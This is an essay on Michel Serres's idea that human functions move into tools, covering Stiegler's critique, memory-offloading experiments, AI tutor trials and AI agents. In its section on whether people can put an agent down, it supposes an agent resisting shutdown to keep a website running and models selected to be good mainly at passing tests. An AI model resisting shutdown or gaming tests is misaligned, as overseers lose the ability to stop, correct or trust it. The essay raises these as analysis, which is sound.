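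Stiegler started from the same prehistorian as Serres and reached a much more pessimistic view. In *Anamnesis and Hypomnesis*, an essay for Ars Industrialis, the association he led, he argues that human memory was outside the body from the start, because a chipped flint already preserves the gesture that made it. He doesn't want people to give up such aids, since the slave boy in the *Meno* can follow a proof only because he can look at a figure in the sand. But he thinks industry has changed what happens when memory moves outside the body. Someone who loses a phone discovers that the numbers were stored only there, and a driver who follows satellite navigation gradually forgets how to find the way.

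Stiegler calls this proletarianisation. Marx had described how a craftsman's skill passed into the machine and left him a worker who merely served it. Stiegler thinks the same now happens to consumers, whose knowledge of how to live passes to equipment and to the service companies that network and control it. He reads the *Phaedrus* as the first account of this process.

Serres and Stiegler could agree on the facts of the lost phone, but they differ about what losing a skill does to a person. Serres thinks it unburdens them and frees them to do something new, while Stiegler thinks it makes them dependent on whoever controls the stored memory. Montaigne's example helps Serres less here than he supposed, because Montaigne owned his books. He could read them in private, and no bookseller could rearrange them.

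### Who runs the shelves, and who can reach them

Barker finds it surprising that Serres says nothing in *Petite Poucette* about how companies design search engines, what power they hold or how money affects the order of results. Serres had, after all, written *The Parasite*, a book about those who live off exchanges between others. Barker's explanation is that Serres cared more about what it's like for a person to learn something than about the system behind it, and knew that knowledge has always had owners.

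That explains the silence, but the argument about concepts is still incomplete. Nobody looks at ten million photographs. The student sees the first page or two, as ranked by the company. A concept also picks out some features and drops others, but she can state the definition of a circle and argue with it, which she usually can't do with a ranking.

Ezratty complains that Serres forgets the people each stage leaves behind, which is only partly fair. In Quebec, Serres said that knowledge would now reach the most distant and the most excluded, and he compared this to giving everyone the vote, which had also seemed reckless to many. But he treated access as nearly settled. When he announced in 2011 that all knowledge was accessible to all, about two-thirds of the world's people were not online. Ezratty also worries about people who overuse the new media, but he relies on a study of television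 and attention in small children, which is weak evidence about students and search engines.

In 2018, Abiteboul and Dowek asked Serres whether people might isolate themselves in like-minded groups. He thought false news was a bigger danger, but conceded that "all progress has a cost" and that this came with universal access to information. He said that every means of communication is both the best and the worst of things, and that we have to live with it. Stiegler similarly held that every technique is both remedy and poison, but he called for a politics of memory in response.

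### What experiments have found

When CNRS Le journal asked the neuropsychologist Francis Eustache whether digital memory frees the mind or weakens it, he said it was too early to tell. Psychologists have tested parts of the question, though.

The best-known work is *Google Effects on Memory* (2011) by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner. In one experiment, 60 students typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would be erased. The students who expected erasure recalled about 30% of the statements afterwards, and the others about 20%. In another experiment, 32 students saved statements into six folders with dull names such as "facts" and "items". Afterwards they named the right folder about half the time but recalled under a quarter of the statements.

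The second result looks like the case of Montaigne and his shelf, but the test made the folders easier to recall than the statements. The students got a hint about each statement before they named its folder, and they had only six folders to choose from, but they had to recall the statements without help.

The replications have had mixed results. Camerer and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated one experiment from each of 21 papers. Thirteen of the findings held up, but the one from Sparrow and colleagues did not. It had seemed to show that hard questions make people think of computers, because participants were slower afterwards to name the colour of computer-related words. Schooler and Storm (2021) repeated the experiment on saving and erasing, and found the loss of memory only when participants had reason to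 trust that the computer would save their work.

Thamus's worry about the appearance of wisdom also has some support. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil had some people look up online how things such as zips work. These people then rated their ability to explain unrelated topics more highly than people who had not searched did.

A few psychologists have looked for a gain rather than a loss. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, Storm and Stone (2015) had people study two files of words in turn. Those who could save the first file before opening the second remembered more of the second. The benefit vanished when saving was unreliable, or when the first file held too few words to interfere with the second. Runge, Frings and Tempel (2019) found that saving a list also helped people do demanding arithmetic afterwards. These are small cases of what Serres describes, in which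 giving up one task leaves a person better able to do another. They also provide evidence that remembering uses up capacity, which Serres never did.

The loss may also be partly avoidable. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of Cognitive Offloading*, had people copy patterns on a screen and varied how easily they could look back at the original. Those who looked back more did the task better but remembered the patterns less well. But in the last of three experiments, with 172 participants, people who had to rely on the screen as much as possible and knew that a memory test was coming avoided almost all of this loss.

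The gains in these studies lasted for minutes and came from setting aside a list of words. Serres was talking about what a civilisation might do once people no longer have to memorise authors such as Tacitus. Researchers can't test that with a randomised experiment, because they can't assign students to live in a period without books.

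## What does exo-Darwinism imply about artificial cognition?

Serres died before chatbots came into general use, and he left only scattered remarks about machines that reason. In a 2018 interview with Abiteboul and Dowek, he discussed the mental faculties in turn. He said that memory had already moved into books and computers, and that the mass of images online was changing imagination, though he couldn't tell whether people were losing it or finding a new relation to images. On reasoning, he said only that some software solves problems we can't. He also called knowledge, as opposed to information, the next challenge for computing, so he seems to have thought machines might help with that too.

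Serres was more definite about work, where he expected computing to destroy far more jobs than it created, although he admitted that nobody had the figures yet. Earlier industrial revolutions had destroyed some trades but created others, as when peasants became factory workers. In perhaps fifty years, he said, work would be rare, and the greatest philosopher of the century would be whoever worked out what a society of leisure should value.

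Serres told Le Monde (2018) that an algorithm is just a series of instructions. The recipe for tarte Tatin is an algorithm, and he thought people would be less afraid if they knew that.

These remarks don't form a theory of artificial intelligence. Exo-Darwinism has implications for it, but Serres didn't draw them himself, so what follows goes beyond what he wrote.

### Reasoning as one more function

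If striking can move from the fist to a hammer, and memory from the head to a book, then reasoning can presumably leave the body as well. A machine that reasons would be a natural part of the same history as the first cut stone.

Serres's idea that tools take over human functions fits a pocket calculator, which does sums that clerks used to do in their heads. It fits less well for software that solves problems "beyond us", because people never could solve those problems themselves. Such software is more like the aircraft, which gave people an ability their bodies had never had. The difference matters when someone has to check the result. A clerk can redo the calculator's sum, but if a program does what no person can, people need another kind of check, such as a second program that verifies a proof line by line.

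The recipe comparison has a similar weakness. Whoever wrote the recipe for tarte Tatin can explain why the apples go in before the pastry. Engineers write the instructions for training a language model, but the training then sets billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually, and the model's answers depend on those numbers. Running the model still means following instructions, so Serres's definition holds, but it offers little comfort because researchers can so far only partly interpret the numbers.

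*L'Incandescent* suggests a stranger continuity, between human thought and physical objects. In passages that Connor translates, Serres says that a glacier records its passage in a valley, that radioactive bodies keep memories and that molecules choose their partners. "Let us not pretend that only we remember", he writes. He concludes that objects have "quasi-cognitive properties", and that beside "I think" there is an "it thinks", as in "it rains". Connor finds that this sometimes comes close to animism, or at least to panpsychism, the view that everything has something like a mind.

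Serres had been moving toward this view for decades. According to Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues, his notebooks from 1960 to 1974 already treat information as something objects exchange among themselves, without a human sender or receiver. If so, thinking was never confined to heads, and a thinking machine is even less new than exo-Darwinism implies.

Other French philosophers of technology were much warier of such language. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) cites a warning against treating machines as "doubles" of human beings, with a soul and a separate existence, even though people design, build and use them. It adds that Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of the life sciences, later objected similarly to phrases such as "conscious machine" and "artificial brain".

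Serres's "it thinks" partly escapes this objection. As in "it rains," the "it" doesn't refer to an agent, so the phrase doesn't put a little person inside the machine. It might even be a good way to describe a program that finds a proof when we don't know whether anyone is there to understand it. But the phrase is too broad. On Serres's account, the shadow on a sundial counts as writing and a scratch on glass as memory, so a chatbot qualifies as thinking, but so does a desk. The phrase therefore doesn't explain how a chatbot differs from a sundial.

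### Is invention what remains?

In *Petite Poucette*, Serres asks what is left on our shoulders once the head, with its memory and calculation, sits on the desk in front of us as a computer. His answer, as translated in the Institute of Network Cultures' critical essay *Of Thumbs and Heads* (2014), is "renewed and living intuition". With teaching stored in the machine, he says, people are free for "the pure pleasure of invention", and he asks, half joking, whether we are "damned to become intelligent".

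Serres is less generous elsewhere in the book. He writes that nobody any longer needs lecturers who act as mouthpieces, reading aloud what students can find online, unless one of them, "original and rare", invents. If inventors are rare among professors, it is hard to see why losing the burden of memory should make inventors of everyone else. The Institute of Network Cultures essay similarly objects that no one is simply damned to become intelligent. It argues that students have to learn to question the technology they use, and that Serres lets teachers off too lightly.

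Serres did think that inventions can come from unplanned encounters. He admired Aristide Boucicaut, who founded the Bon Marché department store in Paris and was the model for the owner in Zola's novel *Au Bonheur des Dames*. In the novel, the owner breaks up his orderly departments so that customers looking for one thing come across another, and sales soar. Serres wanted universities to mix their subjects in the same way, so that people might discover things they weren't looking for.

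The essay objects that universities already resemble shopping malls enough. It prefers the novel's heroine, a shop assistant who studies the new store closely and resists its seduction. Another problem, which the essay doesn't raise, is that Serres's account of invention gives no reason why invention should stay human. If inventions come from putting unrelated things side by side, a machine ought to be good at inventing, because it can hold far more unrelated things than a person can.

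Invention hasn't stayed entirely human, at least in mathematics. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write programs and keeps the ones that score best on an automatic test. It found a new way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of their entries, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

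The problem suited a machine, though. Mathematicians had already stated it precisely, and a computer can check each proposed method, so the system could try many ideas and discard the failures. Nobody can check in that way whether a research question is worth asking. A defender of Serres could therefore make the weaker claim that people still choose the questions and recognise the interesting answers. Even if that is true now, exo-Darwinism gives no reason to expect it to last, since it sets no limit on which functions can leave the body.

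The word "pleasure" may hold up better. People still enjoy chess although computers play it far better, and they could enjoy inventing things even if computers were better at that too. This would suit the society of leisure that Serres described in 2018, when he asked what people would do with all their free time. It is a more modest hope than the one in *Petite Poucette*, where students would need to be good at inventing.

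### What trials of AI tutors show

No experiment has tested whether AI makes people more inventive in Serres's sense. Trials of AI tutors test only whether students learn more when a machine takes over some of the explaining. Two trials reported in 2026 had rather different results.

The more favourable result comes from a trial in Sierra Leone, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, researchers randomly assigned half the classrooms to use Google's Gemini tutor in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Students shared devices in pairs, and their teachers planned the lessons and led discussions. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to ordinary lessons, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The uncertainty was large,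 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write and run the mathematics tests. The design can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the new devices and more structured lessons that came with it.

In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) reports that many teachers said they had gone from "lecturers" to "facilitators" who moved around the room helping pairs of students. Serres would have liked this change, which is close to the end of the teacher as mouthpiece that he had announced. The students' queries also changed. In the first week, 68% were aimed at building a skill and 25% at getting a solution. By the last week, the figures were 90% and 10%.

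But the tutor hardly ever did the students' reasoning for them. It asked guiding questions in about three-quarters of its messages and gave direct solutions in only about 2%. The machine took over part of the teacher's function rather than the student's.

An earlier experiment suggests that the kind of help AI gives matters a great deal. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. A version that offered only tutor-style guidance avoided the harm. If handing over a mental task automatically freed students for something higher, those with the unrestricted version should have done at least as well on the exams.

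Oreopoulos and Low ran their own trial for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Within each school, they randomly chose the grades whose struggling students would practise on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included software without a conversational tutor. Mathematics scores in the chosen grades rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research.

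The Tennessee students had mostly ignored the tutor, although it was one click away. Almost all of them tried it once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Just 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. When Serres told his audience in 2011 that the web had in a sense already transmitted all knowledge, he assumed that students would use what was available to them, which most of these students rarely did.

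In the Sierra Leone trial, students who began with stronger mathematics gained more from the tutor, by an extra 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of prior skill. If that relation holds across the range, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. Serres had hoped that new media would most help the people whom the old schools had shut out, but here the tutor most helped students who already had some idea what to ask.

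### Can people put an agent down?

Serres writes in *Rameaux*, as quoted by Barker, that what people make "departs to seek its fortune in the world" and is born "to a life of its own". Although a single hammer stays where someone leaves it, the lineage of hammers has such a life.

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out using other software, often without anyone approving each one. Here the individual object acts, whether or not the line of objects it belongs to changes. Serres's phrase covers both cases, but exo-Darwinism is a theory about lines. It can partly explain how this year's agents developed from last year's, but is of little use for predicting what a particular agent will do.

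Serres's account of tools also assumes that people can put them down. City dwellers can't do without their lifts and sewers, but only because of their own needs. A sewer does nothing to keep itself in use, whereas an AI agent might. If someone tells an agent to keep a website running no matter what, and switching off the agent would put the website at risk, the agent has a reason to prevent it, even if it has no wish to survive.

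Many agents stop when their users tell them to, and these are still tools in Serres's sense. But putting the tool down now depends partly on how the tool responds. Stopping an agent also may not undo much, because by then it may have sent emails, spent money or started other programs that keep running without it.

The theory would need an account of the object's aims to deal with the agent that resists. Serres places all purposes on the human side, but an agent's behaviour may fit neither what its designers intended nor what its user asked for. The Darwinian half of exo-Darwinism could have helped explain this mismatch. A grower who selects tomatoes for size may end up with large tomatoes that taste of water. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever models score best on its tests may end up with models that are good mainly at passing tests. Serres didn't develop this idea because he was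 more interested in how much time tools save than in how selection works on them.

The theory would also need an account of who is responsible for what the agent does. Serres comes closest with the quasi-object, his name for a thing that organises the people around it, such as the ball in a rugby match. The ball in a sense directs the players, because they run where it goes, but only a player can be penalised for a foul. If an agent books the wrong flight, the traveller, the airline that offered the agent and the company that trained it can each blame the others, and the idea of the quasi-object doesn't settle who is responsible.

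In *Genesis*, which Barker also quotes, Serres contrasts humans with baboons, whose alliances shift from minute to minute. He says that objects steady human relations and make "our history slow". Banknotes and boundary stones do this because they stay much the same from year to year. An artificial agent that its makers replace every few months, and that behaves differently each time, seems more likely to unsettle the relations around it than to steady them.

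Serres also turned to law in *The Natural Contract* (1990), which proposed a contract between humanity and nature. Critics objected that nobody could sign it on nature's behalf. He replied in *Le Monde* that nobody had signed Rousseau's social contract either, that some countries were beginning to treat nature as a subject of law, and that the Pyrenees National Park might one day sue visitors who abused it. Serres did not extend this idea to AI agents, though someone could. But the park needs rights because people can harm it, whereas the pressing question about an AI agent is who pays when it harms somebody. Company law is probably a better model, because a company has money to pay damages and directors whom a court can question.

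### Connor's doubt

In his 2008 lecture, Connor praises Serres at length but finds him "much less persuasive" when he tries to show the implications and applications of his thought. Connor is referring to Serres's writing on evil, where Serres traces evil to belonging and to the urge to own a place by dirtying it. Connor answers that not all evil comes from belonging. He wasn't discussing technology, but his criticism also fits the remark about tarte Tatin, where Serres expects a true but very general statement to settle a particular fear.

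Keith Moser, who has written a book on Serres, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Michel Serres's Encyclopedic Philosophical Vision of an Ever-Changing Human Landscape*, Moser (2017) credits Serres with predicting the future "with astonishing accuracy". Serres's record on AI is less impressive. He noticed early that reasoning, like memory before it, was moving outside the head, and he took the loss of work seriously. But his forecast that work will be rare in "perhaps" fifty years is hard to get wrong, and he seems not to have foreseen machines that act on goals.

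Connor himself offers the best reply on Serres's behalf. He calls Serres's thought "prepositional", meaning that it comes before any settled position and points towards one. It is valuable because it gives readers a feel for the scale on which they now have to think. On this reading, it is a mistake to ask Serres for a theory of liability. Serres had seen that people come to depend on things that depend on them, and anyone who starts from there will soon ask what happens when such a thing has aims of its own.

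That is a fair defence of a philosopher who died in 2019, though his own standard was stricter. In the 2011 address he said that philosophers' job is to anticipate the knowledge and practices to come, and he accused them, himself included, of having failed at it. The defence also works better for the climate or the bomb than for an artificial agent. Seeing the true scale of the first two was a large part of understanding them, but understanding an agent depends a good deal on details that are invisible at that scale, such as what its training rewarded and whether it stops when told to.
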